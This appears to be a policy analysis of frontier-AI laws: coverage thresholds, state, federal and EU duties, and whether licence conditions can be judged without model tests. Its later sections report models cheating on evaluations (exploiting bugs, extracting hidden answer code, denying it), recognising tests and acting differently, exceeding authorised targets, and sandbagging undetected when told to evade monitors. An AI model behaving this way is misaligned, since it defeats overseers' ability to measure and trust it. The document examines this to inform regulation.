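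| Anthropic's proposal | More than 10^25 operations | Above $500 million a year in AI revenue, or above $1 billion a year in AI research and development | An agency, reviewing at least yearly |
| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | Computing worth more than $100 million at US cloud prices | Offers the system to others and had at least $500 million in related revenue the previous year | Homeland Security, yearly |
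| EU AI Act | Presumption above 10^25 operations, which the developer can rebut | None | European Commission |
| Ball and Ramakrishnan's clause | None | More than $1 billion on covered research last year, or planned this year | Left open |

The three state tests are nearly identical, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. New York's original law, however, counted a company as a large developer if it had trained a frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on computing (A&O Shearman, *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*). That test was fairly close to what Ball and Ramakrishnan recommend. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), Governor Kathy Hochul had complained that the law imposed broad obligations "without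 adequate specificity". In March 2026 she signed amendments that brought the law into line with California's, and they take effect on 1 January 2027.

Congress has been moving the other way. ArcaMax, a news site, reported that the June 2026 draft of what became the FRONTIER Act defined large developers as those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lowered the revenue threshold to $50 million over three years and added a spending test. Because the thresholds are three-year totals, a company with steady finances would reach the top tier at about $1.7 billion in annual revenue and $3.3 billion in annual AI spending.

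Anthropic (2026), itself a frontier developer, proposed the only test in the table that joins revenue and spending with "or". The choice between "or" and "and" can matter more than the figures. Bullock and colleagues describe how SB 1047 moved from one to the other. The version that California's Senate passed in May 2024 covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or any model expected to perform as well as one trained with that much computing in 2024. The final version removed the performance test and required a training cost above $100 million as well as the compute. The earlier version reduced the risk of missing strong models that needed little computing, while the later one reduced the risk of covering cheap models.

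### Five invented companies

To compare the tests, the computing first needs a price. On Nvidia B200 chips running at half their peak speed, 10^26 operations take about 24.7 million chip-hours. If a chip costs $3 an hour to rent, an assumed price, then 10^26 operations cost about $74 million. The five companies are these, each with the same finances for the past three years:

- **A large public company** takes in $60 billion a year, $3 billion of it from its best model, spends $8 billion on AI development and trained that model with 5 × 10^26 operations (about $370 million).
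- **A rich laboratory** lives on investors' money, sells and releases nothing, spends $2 billion a year and has trained a model with 3 × 10^26 operations (about $220 million).
- **A fast follower** earns $700 million a year from AI, spends $150 million on research and trained its model with 4 × 10^25 operations (about $30 million), learning partly from a stronger model's answers.
- **An open-weight developer abroad** earns $200 million a year, spends $400 million and publishes the weights of a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations (about $150 million).
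- **A split group** has three companies under one parent, each spending $400 million a year on AI development. The first did the initial training with 8 × 10^25 operations, the second did as much reinforcement learning again, and the third earns $900 million a year selling the result.

| Company | Three state laws | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's proposal | AI Kill Switch Act | EU line | $1 billion clause |
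|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large public company | Large | Very large | Covered | Covered | Above | Covered |
| Rich laboratory | Frontier, not large | Frontier, not large | Covered | Not covered | Above, but unreleased | Covered |
| Fast follower | Not covered | Not covered | Covered | Not covered | Above | Not covered |
| Open-weight developer abroad | Frontier, not large | Large | Not covered | Not covered | Above | Not covered |
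| Split group | Large in New York and Illinois, arguable in California | Arguable | Only if counted together | Seller covered | Above | Only if counted together |

Every test covers the public company, though there is some uncertainty under the Kill Switch Act. A company that builds its model into a free search engine would have to work out how much revenue the model brought in. The state laws avoid this problem by counting all revenue.

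The rich laboratory is a more troubling case. It has one of the strongest models in the group and uses it only in-house, where outsiders see least. California would still require it to report serious incidents, but not to publish a safety framework. SB 53's text in AGORA describes the upper category as meant for "well-resourced" developers, but revenue is a poor measure of the resources of a company funded by investors. The FRONTIER Act has the same gap. The laboratory's three-year spending of $6 billion is six times the bill's lower figure, but the bill also requires some revenue. Replacing "and" with "or" between the spending and revenue requirements would fix this.

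Only Anthropic's test and the EU line cover the fast follower. Distillation, which trains a smaller model on a larger one's outputs, lets a company approach the larger model's abilities for far less money. New York's original law treated a distilled model as a frontier model if its computing cost more than $5 million, compared with the ordinary floor of $100 million. The amendments dropped that rule, so New York's law no longer has a category for the product most likely to follow the frontier cheaply. Even the old rule might have missed this company, because a developer also had to spend $100 million in total to be covered.

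Whether a law covers the foreign developer depends more on which sum the law uses than on where the company is. According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, the state laws apply to any developer whose models people in those states can use. They would be hard to enforce against a company with no American staff or assets. The Kill Switch Act might work better through an intermediary. According to a summary by the bill-tracking site PolicyRisk, the bill covers a company that runs or offers a covered system to third parties, so it would cover an American cloud provider earning $500 million from this foreign model. The provider could shut down its own service, but not the copies that others had downloaded.

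### Splitting a company to stay under the line

Ball and Ramakrishnan consider the objection that a developer might divide its research budget among several companies to avoid being covered. They answer that courts can already "pierce the corporate veil", holding owners responsible for what a shell company does, and that bankruptcy, labour and banking law all have tests for treating linked companies as one. They add that, with so few frontier developers, an attempt would be obvious.

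The second part of the answer is persuasive, but the first needs clearer drafting. Their own sample clause applies to an "individual or entity" and doesn't mention affiliates, so it could be read to count each member of the hypothetical group separately. The group would spend $1.2 billion a year, but no member would spend more than $400 million. A regulator could probably win the argument, though perhaps only after a long case. The state laws avoid this problem for revenue by adding up the revenue of all companies under common control, direct or indirect.

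They settle it less clearly for compute. SB 53 defines a frontier developer as a person who has used or intends to use enough computing to pass the threshold. In the invented group, each of the two training companies used 8 × 10^25 operations, so a lawyer could argue that California has no frontier developer to regulate, although the finished model took 1.6 × 10^26. The amended RAISE Act, as printed by the New York State Senate (2026), defines a "person" to include a group "acting in concert", which closes most of this gap. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) has the same wording.

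The FRONTIER Act has a different flaw. Its definition of an affiliate mentions only control "through an intermediary". Read literally, this leaves out a sales company that the developer owns directly, which is a common arrangement. The omission looks like a drafting mistake, and a judge might well treat direct control as covered, but using the state laws' phrase "directly or indirectly" would remove the doubt.

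Control tests also miss partnerships in which neither company controls the other. For example, a cloud company might hold 40 per cent of a laboratory, pay for its computing and sell its models. Illinois will collect some information about such ties, because large developers there must file a yearly statement of who owns them. A private company must list everyone who owns 5 per cent or more. A publicly traded one must list only those who own 50 per cent or more, so the cloud company's stake would not appear if the laboratory were publicly traded.

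### How falling costs move the lines

Training gets cheaper in two ways. Computing itself costs less each year, and better methods need fewer operations to reach the same ability. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the price of computing halves every two years and the operations needed for a given ability halve every year. After four years, crossing the 10^26 line would cost

$74 million ÷ 4 = $18.5 million.

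Many more companies could afford to train a model above the threshold. Maldonado cites projections by Epoch AI, a research group, that roughly 30 notable models will exceed it by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. She calls the result a compliance tax on models that come nowhere near posing a catastrophic risk.

That may be too quick. On the same assumptions, a model trained with 10^26 operations in four years would be as capable as one that needs 1.6 × 10^27 today. Measured against the best models of its time it would be unremarkable, but if today's strongest models are dangerous, this one would be too. A legislature that wants to watch the newest systems should raise the line as costs fall. If it is worried about a fixed level of danger, it should lower it, because an ability that takes 10^26 operations now would then take

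10^26 ÷ 16 = 6.25 × 10^24

operations, at a cost of about $1.2 million.

A threshold set in dollars allows more computing as computing gets cheaper. Today $100 million buys 1.35 × 10^26 operations, and after four years it would buy 5.4 × 10^26. A frontier company whose budget stays the same would remain equally far above the threshold. But much stronger models would fall below it, since the best model a company could train by then for just under $100 million would match one that takes about 8.6 × 10^27 operations today. Ball and Ramakrishnan's preference for a dollar threshold therefore makes sense if the aim is to supervise the leading companies, and much less if it is to stop a particular ability from spreading.

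Fixed dollar thresholds can also cover more companies over time. A developer that spends $300 million a year and doubles its budget annually would pass $1 billion in less than two years. Inflation has the same effect, but more slowly. At 3 per cent a year, a $500 million threshold would be worth about $444 million after four years, which is presumably why Anthropic's revenue figure adjusts for inflation.

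The Kill Switch Act combines the two kinds of threshold. Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models* describes its test as $100 million of computing "at prevailing U.S. cloud prices". If that means prices on the day an official checks, the computing for the split group's model would cost about $119 million now and $59 million in two years, so the law would stop covering the model even though it had not changed. SB 1047 avoided this by using prices at the start of training.

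The power to update a threshold matters as much as its starting value. The FRONTIER Act would require the Under Secretary of Commerce to review its figures at least every two years, but she could only raise them. She would also have to set each figure so that it covers the developers whose activities present catastrophic risk. If more efficient training made a model trained with 10^25 operations dangerous, she could not lower the compute threshold to cover its developer without a new Act of Congress. Anthropic expects the compute needed for dangerous models to fall over time, and suggests that a capability threshold may then make sense.

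### Firms behind the frontier

Ball and Ramakrishnan worry less about evasion than about dangerous abilities spreading widely, so that companies far below any spending threshold could help someone build a biological weapon. They argue that regulating the leaders would still be necessary because the newest systems would bring their own risks, including deception during training, but they write that they have no very good answer for everyone else. If only a few smaller companies had the dangerous ability, a separate set of entity-based rules might cover them. Beyond that, they suggest investing heavily in protecting critical infrastructure, and they doubt that strict controls on possessing models would work without close international cooperation. California's legislature similarly found in SB 53 that smaller companies may one day pose catastrophic risk and that further legislation may then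 be needed.

The reply is sound as far as it goes, because the existence of small dangerous firms is no reason to leave large ones alone. How reassuring it is depends on how long smaller firms take to catch up. At the rates assumed above, the cost of reaching a given ability falls by a factor of about 2.8 a year. An ability that first needs a $1 billion training run would therefore cost $10 million after about four and a half years. If methods improved twice as fast, so that the operations needed fell to a quarter each year, that drop would take about two years and eight months. Distillation could shorten either period considerably. A government would have that long to strengthen hospitals and power grids, and to decide what to do about the smaller firms that follow.

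Lower thresholds would cover some of them, but would also include firms that pose little danger. Capability tests would be more precise, but someone would have to test the models of companies that the law does not yet cover, and those companies have the least reason to cooperate. President Biden's 2023 executive order avoided this problem for one risk by setting a threshold of 10^23 operations, a thousandth of its general threshold, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Developers know what kind of data they are using before training starts, so the trigger required no model evaluation. The lower threshold would not have applied to a general chatbot trained on a great deal of virology along with other material.

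## What laws and bills already ask of large developers

Large developers already have legal duties in several jurisdictions. The European Union's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Illinois enacted SB 315 in 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. These laws overlap enough that a legislature could build a licence largely from duties developers already have.

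### Safety frameworks

SB 53 lets a large developer choose the risk thresholds and safeguards in the safety framework it must publish. The developer can also weaken them if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. California can therefore punish a developer for violating its framework, but not for choosing weak thresholds or safeguards. New York's amended Act and the Illinois law take the same approach.

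The EU is more specific about content. Its AI Act requires companies whose models pose "systemic risk" to assess and reduce that risk, and a code of practice from July 2025 explains how. Companies that sign the code must send their framework to the Commission's AI Office and analyse four risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined, but companies that don't sign must still show in some other way that they comply with the Act.

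The FRONTIER Act, the main House bill, would give a new Under Secretary of Commerce 180 days to write minimum requirements for frameworks and would require a review of them every year, according to the text published by the U.S. House of Representatives. The Under Secretary could require, for example, that every framework name the person who can stop a release, and could check this without testing a model. It would be much harder to judge whether a company's risk thresholds are strict enough.

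### Reports before a release

California's SB 53 requires a developer to publish a report on each new or substantially modified frontier model by the day it releases the model. The report covers the model's intended uses and restrictions, and a large developer must also summarise its catastrophic risk assessments and say to what extent outside evaluators took part. No official has to read the report before the release. The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so the state could penalise a company that lied in its report. New York will require similar reports.

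New York's original Act would have gone further by barring large developers from releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the amendments of March 2026 removed that ban. Such a ban is much closer to a licence condition than a reporting duty is, although enforcing it would have required someone to judge the model's risk.

Companies that sign the EU code send the AI Office a report on each covered model by the time they put it on the market. The AI Office receives more information than the Californian public does, but companies do not need its approval to release a model.

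### Incident reports

A developer has 15 days to tell California's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident, or 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority if people face imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York will allow 72 hours. The EU code's deadlines range from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for less urgent categories.

The definition of a reportable incident matters at least as much as the deadline for reporting it. In California, a theft of model weights or a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a foreign intelligence service stole a developer's best model, the developer might therefore have nothing to report until someone got hurt. The FRONTIER Act drops the injury condition for both theft and loss of control. The EU code gives signatories five days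 to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of weights.

Senator Maria Cantwell, the top Democrat on the Commerce Committee, would go further. According to Crowell & Moring, her plan would also make developers report dangerous hacking abilities, failures of critical safeguards and unsafe "recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems help build their successors. A company would have to test its models to discover some of these, and outsiders would find them harder to verify than the theft of a file.

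### Whistleblowers

SB 53 protects employees who report catastrophic danger or violations of the Act to the authorities or to managers who can address the problem. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on what they have done about the concern. An employee who suffers retaliation can sue and recover legal fees.

This protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who trains models and notices something alarming would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which mostly concerns breaches of the law. New York's Act has no equivalent section. Connecticut has adopted a separate law focused on whistleblowers and internal risk reporting, according to Jonathan Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie. In the EU, the general directive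 protecting whistleblowers has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

The federal bill has moved backwards on whistleblower protection. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) said the June draft would turn the leading state rules against retaliation into national ones, but the July bill has no whistleblower section. That is a serious omission for a law about company conduct, since an employee may be the only person who knows that a company's practices don't match its published framework.

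### Audits

Illinois is the only one of the three states that requires an outside audit. Its annual independent compliance audits start in 2028, according to Tam. California requires companies only to describe how they use outside evaluators, so a company can comply by describing very little. The EU code generally calls for outside evaluators to test the riskiest models, unless a company can show that its model is similar to a safe one or cannot find a qualified evaluator.

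The FRONTIER Act would require every large developer to hire an auditor within a year of enactment and every year after that. If Congress passed it in spring 2027, the first federal deadline would fall a few months after the Illinois audits begin.

### Penalties and permission to operate

California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation of SB 53. New York's maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with $20 billion in revenue could be fined up to $600 million in the EU, compared with $1 million, or 0.005 per cent of its revenue, for a single violation in California.

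None of the three state laws sets up a licence that a developer could be refused or lose. A developer that broke its framework would pay a penalty but could keep selling the model. New York comes closest to licensing, because a large developer must file a disclosure statement with a new office in the Department of Financial Services, but this is only registration. The EU is a partial exception, since the Commission can restrict a model or order its withdrawal from the market, but a company doesn't need the Commission's permission to start.

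### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The Associated Press reported that it commits them to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. All three concern how the company is run, and an inspector could confirm that each exists without examining a model.

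The accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable, though Trump called it "morally binding". InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, whose company signed the accord, welcomed it but argued that one company abandoning its voluntary commitments would be enough to put the public at risk. A company under financial pressure has the strongest reason to abandon an expensive promise, so it is probably the one a regulator should worry about most.

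### The proposals in Congress

No federal law yet imposes any of these duties on frontier developers. The main proposals stood as follows in early December 2026.

| Proposal | Status | Who is behind it | Main addition to the state duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July version | Introduced in the House as H.R. 9925 | Representatives Jay Obernolte (Republican) and Lori Trahan (Democrat), with co-sponsors from both parties | Federal minimum standards, annual audits, licensed assessors for the largest firms |
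| FRONTIER Act, revised | Summary published 19 November, full text to follow | Trahan | Wider incident reporting, plus disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement |
| SAFE AI Act | Outline published 19 November | Representatives Sara Jacobs, Don Beyer (Democrats) and Celeste Maloy (Republican) | Outside checks and a targeted emergency power |
| Senate duty of care | Under negotiation in September, with no published text | Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz (Republicans) and Amy Klobuchar (Democrat) | A duty to design products to prevent catastrophic risks |
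| Cantwell's plan | Published in October | Senator Maria Cantwell (Democrat) | Enforceable federal standards and continuous independent testing |
| Anthropic's draft | Leaked in October | Anthropic | Regular reviews by evaluators registered with the Commerce Department |

The July version of the FRONTIER Act is the only one of the six that is a formal bill. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January unless both chambers pass it first. Nat Purser, whose institute promotes independent audits, called it "the strongest ai safety proposal to date" in an endorsement that Capitol Releases reproduced. Representative Suhas Subramanyam, one of its sponsors, described it as "not perfect" and only a first step (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). Obernolte has not signed on to Trahan's new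 version, according to Lau and colleagues, and she may go ahead without him.

In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, Beyer said that the SAFE AI Act's drafters were still asking experts for comments on the text. Senator Mark Warner has proposed a different SAFE AI Act, in which the National Institute of Standards and Technology would lead a process for testing and verifying models.

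Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the Senate negotiators disagreed most about who would run the safety tests. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts to verify and test their models. A duty of care can apply without such tests, as it would have under SB 1047, but the negotiators also wanted the government to be able to block unsafe releases, which would require evidence about the model. In January, Thune and Cruz will lose the majority that gave them control of the talks, and Cantwell's party will gain it.

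Anthropic's draft, which Politico published on 16 October, drew the most criticism. Developers would have to test their models, publish safety plans, protect whistleblowers and report major incidents, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Hashim's main objection in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (2026) was that evaluators could certify themselves without meeting any standards. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI predicted that auditors would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. The Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or define a safe model, so only Congress could tighten the rules. Hashim did consider the draft's security provisions better than those in the FRONTIER Act.

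Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the company would revise the draft's part on state law. On 30 November Amodei published five principles for legislation that go well beyond the draft. They include independent testing, government power to block unsafe models and outside evaluators with "employee-like access" to the company, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Representative Greg Casar responded that Congress should ban AI too powerful for humans to control.

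Trump could veto any of these measures. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each chamber, which is 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone votes. Even with the majorities they won in November, Democrats would need up to 31 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators.

### The dispute over state law

Trump has also tried to weaken state AI laws without Congress. In December 2025 he ordered the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge them in court, and in July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a statement that would treat some as already overridden. In Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), Alan Butler, who heads the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), argues that neither the president nor the commission has the power to override state laws. Congress does, so the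 wording of the FRONTIER Act matters.

The July version would stop states from imposing on AI developers "new substantive obligations" related to catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. The summary from Rep. Trahan's office lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the kind of law the clause is meant to override, though a lawyer could argue that SB 53's obligations aren't new because it is already in force. California's whistleblower rules would probably survive, since they fall outside the three subjects.

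Obernolte wants a single national standard to avoid a patchwork of state rules. At a December panel, Matt Schruers of the Computer and Communications Industry Association pointed to a real conflict in state laws, some of which require companies to verify users' ages while also restricting the personal data that verification needs (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Those laws concern online safety, though. The state laws on frontier AI are nearly identical, and a company that reports an incident within New York's 72 hours will usually have met California's ordinary deadline too. The patchwork is not yet much of a burden for frontier developers, but it could become one if states start to diverge.

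Bullock, the lawyer who criticised Anthropic's draft, accepted the need for a federal law. In Bullock (2026), *Congress Should Do Something*, he called the June draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good because it overrode so much state law. The draft would have restricted states for three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. At the December panel, Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, objected that "three years is a lifetime in AI". The July clause covers fewer subjects, but the sponsors' summary gives no end date for it.

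Trahan's revision, the SAFE AI Act outline and Amodei's November principles would set federal minimum requirements and let states be stricter. The advocacy groups that signed a September letter to Senate leaders with Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) also support this approach. The Senate draft and Anthropic's October draft would have overridden at least some state law.

Even with a federal floor, someone has to decide which law is stricter. New York's Act requires reporting within 72 hours but no audit, while a federal law might require an audit but allow more time to report. A court that compared the laws as a whole might find New York's weaker and set aside its 72-hour deadline. Comparing them duty by duty would preserve the deadline. Trahan could settle this in one sentence when she publishes the full text.

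### The nearest things to a licence

Representative Pramila Jayapal's National AI Charter Act is the only one of these plans that would require a company to get permission to operate. Under the framework she released on 1 October, an AI company worth $1 billion or more would need a charter from Congress, and smaller companies would get one from a new federal authority. All would need reapproval every ten years. Executives would certify compliance every quarter under penalty of perjury. High-risk systems would also need federal approval before release, so part of the plan depends on testing models.

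Jayapal has not yet introduced a bill, and her framework does not define "AI company", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). A threshold based on market value could also cover many businesses that have never trained a frontier model. The plan is modeled on national banks, but an agency charters those banks using published criteria. Congress itself chartered two banks, in 1791 and 1816, and both lost their federal charters after political fights over renewal. A frontier developer out of favor with the majority party could face similar trouble.

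Gottheimer and Lawler's American AI Security Act, which includes an NSA review before release, comes closest to requiring permission for each model. But it leaves out most of what a company licence would cover, such as who has access to the weights and whether the company follows its own safety framework.

The FRONTIER Act requires a licence for organizations that assess the largest developers, while the developers themselves only have to register. To get a licence, an evaluator must submit a plan, prove its independence and persuade the Under Secretary that its methods are adequate. It can lose the licence for failing to follow the plan. Congress could extend licensing to developers by making the framework, the audits and the incident reports conditions of a licence, and letting the Under Secretary withdraw it when a company breaks them.

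## Which licence conditions can be judged without testing a model

A company that loses its licence will probably go to court, and the regulator will have to defend its evidence. Personnel files and dated reports are fairly easy to defend, but model evaluation scores are much harder, because in 2026 the same model could get very different scores depending on how the testers ran the test and counted the answers.

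### One model, several scores

In June, METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI systems, measured the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model before GPT-6 Astra. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. It exploited bugs in the test environment, and on one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The measured time horizon therefore depended on how METR scored the cheating.

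| How METR scored the cheating | Time horizon | 95 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out altogether | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

METR regarded none of the three figures as a robust measurement. Suppose a licence required extra security for any model with a time horizon above 40 hours. The company could cite 11.3 hours and the regulator 71 hours, both from METR's data. It isn't obvious who would be right. A model that steals the answer hasn't done the task, but a regulator worried about hacking would want to know how well it can steal.

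The UK's AI Security Institute found that all five frontier models it tested cheated on hacking tasks, and most did not acknowledge it when asked, according to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026).

The software around a model can affect its test result as much as the scoring does. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, reports two scores for Astra, 62.7 per cent and 99.9 per cent. The difference came mainly from the harness, the software that passes the game to the model and controls what the model can retain between moves. With the standard harness, Astra kept only the notes it wrote. The other harness also preserved its hidden reasoning and compressed long conversations, using features that OpenAI designed. With that harness,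 Astra scored 96.7 per cent even with its reasoning effort set to "none".

ARC Prize reports both numbers because they measure different things. The standard harness score compares companies' models under the same conditions, while the other shows what a model can do with its maker's own tools. A licensing authority would probably care more about the second, since an attacker would use the best tools available. People easily confuse the two. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admitted that the site's launch coverage had compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8 per cent on the standard harness.

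Companies already contest scores they think are too low. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) showed that Sol did far better once its harness retained reasoning and compressed conversations. OpenAI had little more than its reputation at stake. A company whose licence depended on the score would have a much stronger reason to argue about settings, but it would want its model to look less capable.

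A developer that challenged a regulator's test result in court would not necessarily win. In *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. NRDC* (1983), the US Supreme Court told judges to be at their most deferential when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science. A regulator that had published its test harness and its rule on cheating in advance would be in a reasonable position. But it would have to write those rules before seeing the models, and METR didn't trust its result for Sol even though it already had a standard rule on cheating.

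### Models that recognise a test

Publishing the method in advance also doesn't help if a model behaves differently because it has noticed the test. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, gave 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked them which were which. On a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each scored higher than the same company's older ones. These scores are probably an upper limit, because a model that can spot a test when asked may not think about it otherwise.

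The evidence on whether models act on this knowledge is mixed. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34 per cent of runs of one test environment, but in only 7 per cent when the prompt began by saying that the environment was part of a benchmark. The rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57 to 53 per cent. Peralice called the finding tentative because the experiment took a couple of days and used one deliberately obvious trap. Anthropic's own data point the same way for Mythos 5.2, the same model with looser safeguards. In 43 per cent of its audit transcripts, Anthropic found internal signs that the model had treated the situation as a test and let that shape a real choice. The figure for Opus 5.5 was 36 per cent. But cheema (2026) complained in *Anthropic should measure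 the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

OpenAI has found a case where test awareness made models look worse. Two of its researchers, Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen, compared how well six models respected warnings in a test and in similar situations in real use. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), all six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. The likely reason is that some models misjudged the test's purpose. Those that correctly thought it was about respecting warnings respected them 61.3 per cent of the time. Those that thought it was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in the text did so only 22.8 per cent of the time, perhaps because they took the warning for an attack. The researchers matched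 the test cases to real ones only approximately.

A regulator therefore can't correct for test awareness by adding a safety margin, because it doesn't know whether the error makes a model look safer or less safe. A company that failed a test could cite Hsu and Arnesen, while critics of a company that passed could cite Fable 5.2. Test awareness may also leave the regulator with no result. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that one outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment of a frontier model because the model so often mentioned that it was being tested. If a licence had required that assessment and the regulator hadn't waived the requirement, the company would have broken a condition without any failure in its own procedures.

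### What tests still catch

Evaluations are still useful, because a regulator can act on some findings without an exact score. OpenAI's tests, for example, showed that Astra had reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's safety framework. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), that means the model can, with the right tools and access, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

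Despite the three unreliable numbers for Sol, METR also concluded that the model was not far ahead of the best existing models and could not fully automate AI research. It based this on other scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI progress.

Tests can also separate models clearly. Gray Swan, a start-up, measured how often models gamed the scoring in 25 scenarios instead of doing the task. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports rates from 0.8 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Scoring details alone are unlikely to explain such a large difference. Still, Fable 5.2 was among the seven best, and its low rate may partly reflect its ability to recognise tests, which peralice observed.

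Developers are also improving the tests. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI built a test that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether it goes beyond its authorised target. Sol did so 48 per cent of the time without its production safeguards, and Astra never did. Six days after Astra's release, OpenAI added a caution to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

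A model that breaks into a well-defended system during a test has shown that it can do so, but one that fails might lack the ability, have had the wrong harness, or be holding back. When OpenAI instructed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could underperform on purpose without detection. Tests of ability are therefore much better at showing that a model has a dangerous ability than that it lacks one, and a licence that depends on passing them requires evidence that it lacks one. Tests of behaviour are weaker still, since Hsu and Arnesen's results suggest that even a failed test can mislead. In a statement carried by RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ*, OpenAI says it wants its models to behave well "across far more situations than we can ever test".

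### Sorting the conditions

What an inspector would need to know to decide whether a company had broken a condition puts possible licence conditions into three groups.

| Group | Example | What settles it | Role of model tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record-based | Vetting staff who can copy the weights | Personnel files and interviews | None |
| Record-based | Keeping logs of who accessed the weights | The logs, checked against other systems | None |
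| Record-based | Reporting a theft of weights within 72 hours | When the company knew and when it reported | None |
| Record-based | Telling the truth in filings | The filing, compared with internal documents | None, even if the filing describes a test |
| Capability-linked | Following a framework whose steps begin at a set level of ability | Records of the steps, plus a finding on the level | Indirect |
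| Capability-linked | Making security stricter as models become more dangerous | Security records, plus a finding on the danger | Indirect |
| Safety judgement | Having sufficient safeguards | Attempts to defeat the safeguards, and a view of the remaining risk | Essential |
| Safety judgement | Releasing only safe models | Evidence of what the model can and tends to do | Essential |

Whether a condition can be judged without testing a model can depend on its wording. The FRONTIER Act's 72-hour reporting deadline starts when a developer has enough facts for a reasonable belief that a critical safety incident has occurred. If weights were stolen, intrusion alerts and emails would usually show when that was. The bill also counts a model deceiving its developer to get round controls as an incident, but only if this "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk", so whether the developer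 should have reported the deception depends on what the model can do.

An inspector can check whether a company reported a model test truthfully by comparing the published score with the score in the company's files. The inspector does not have to decide whether the test was any good. The bill's ban on false statements in release reports works this way, since it applies only to statements the developer knows are inaccurate or misleading.

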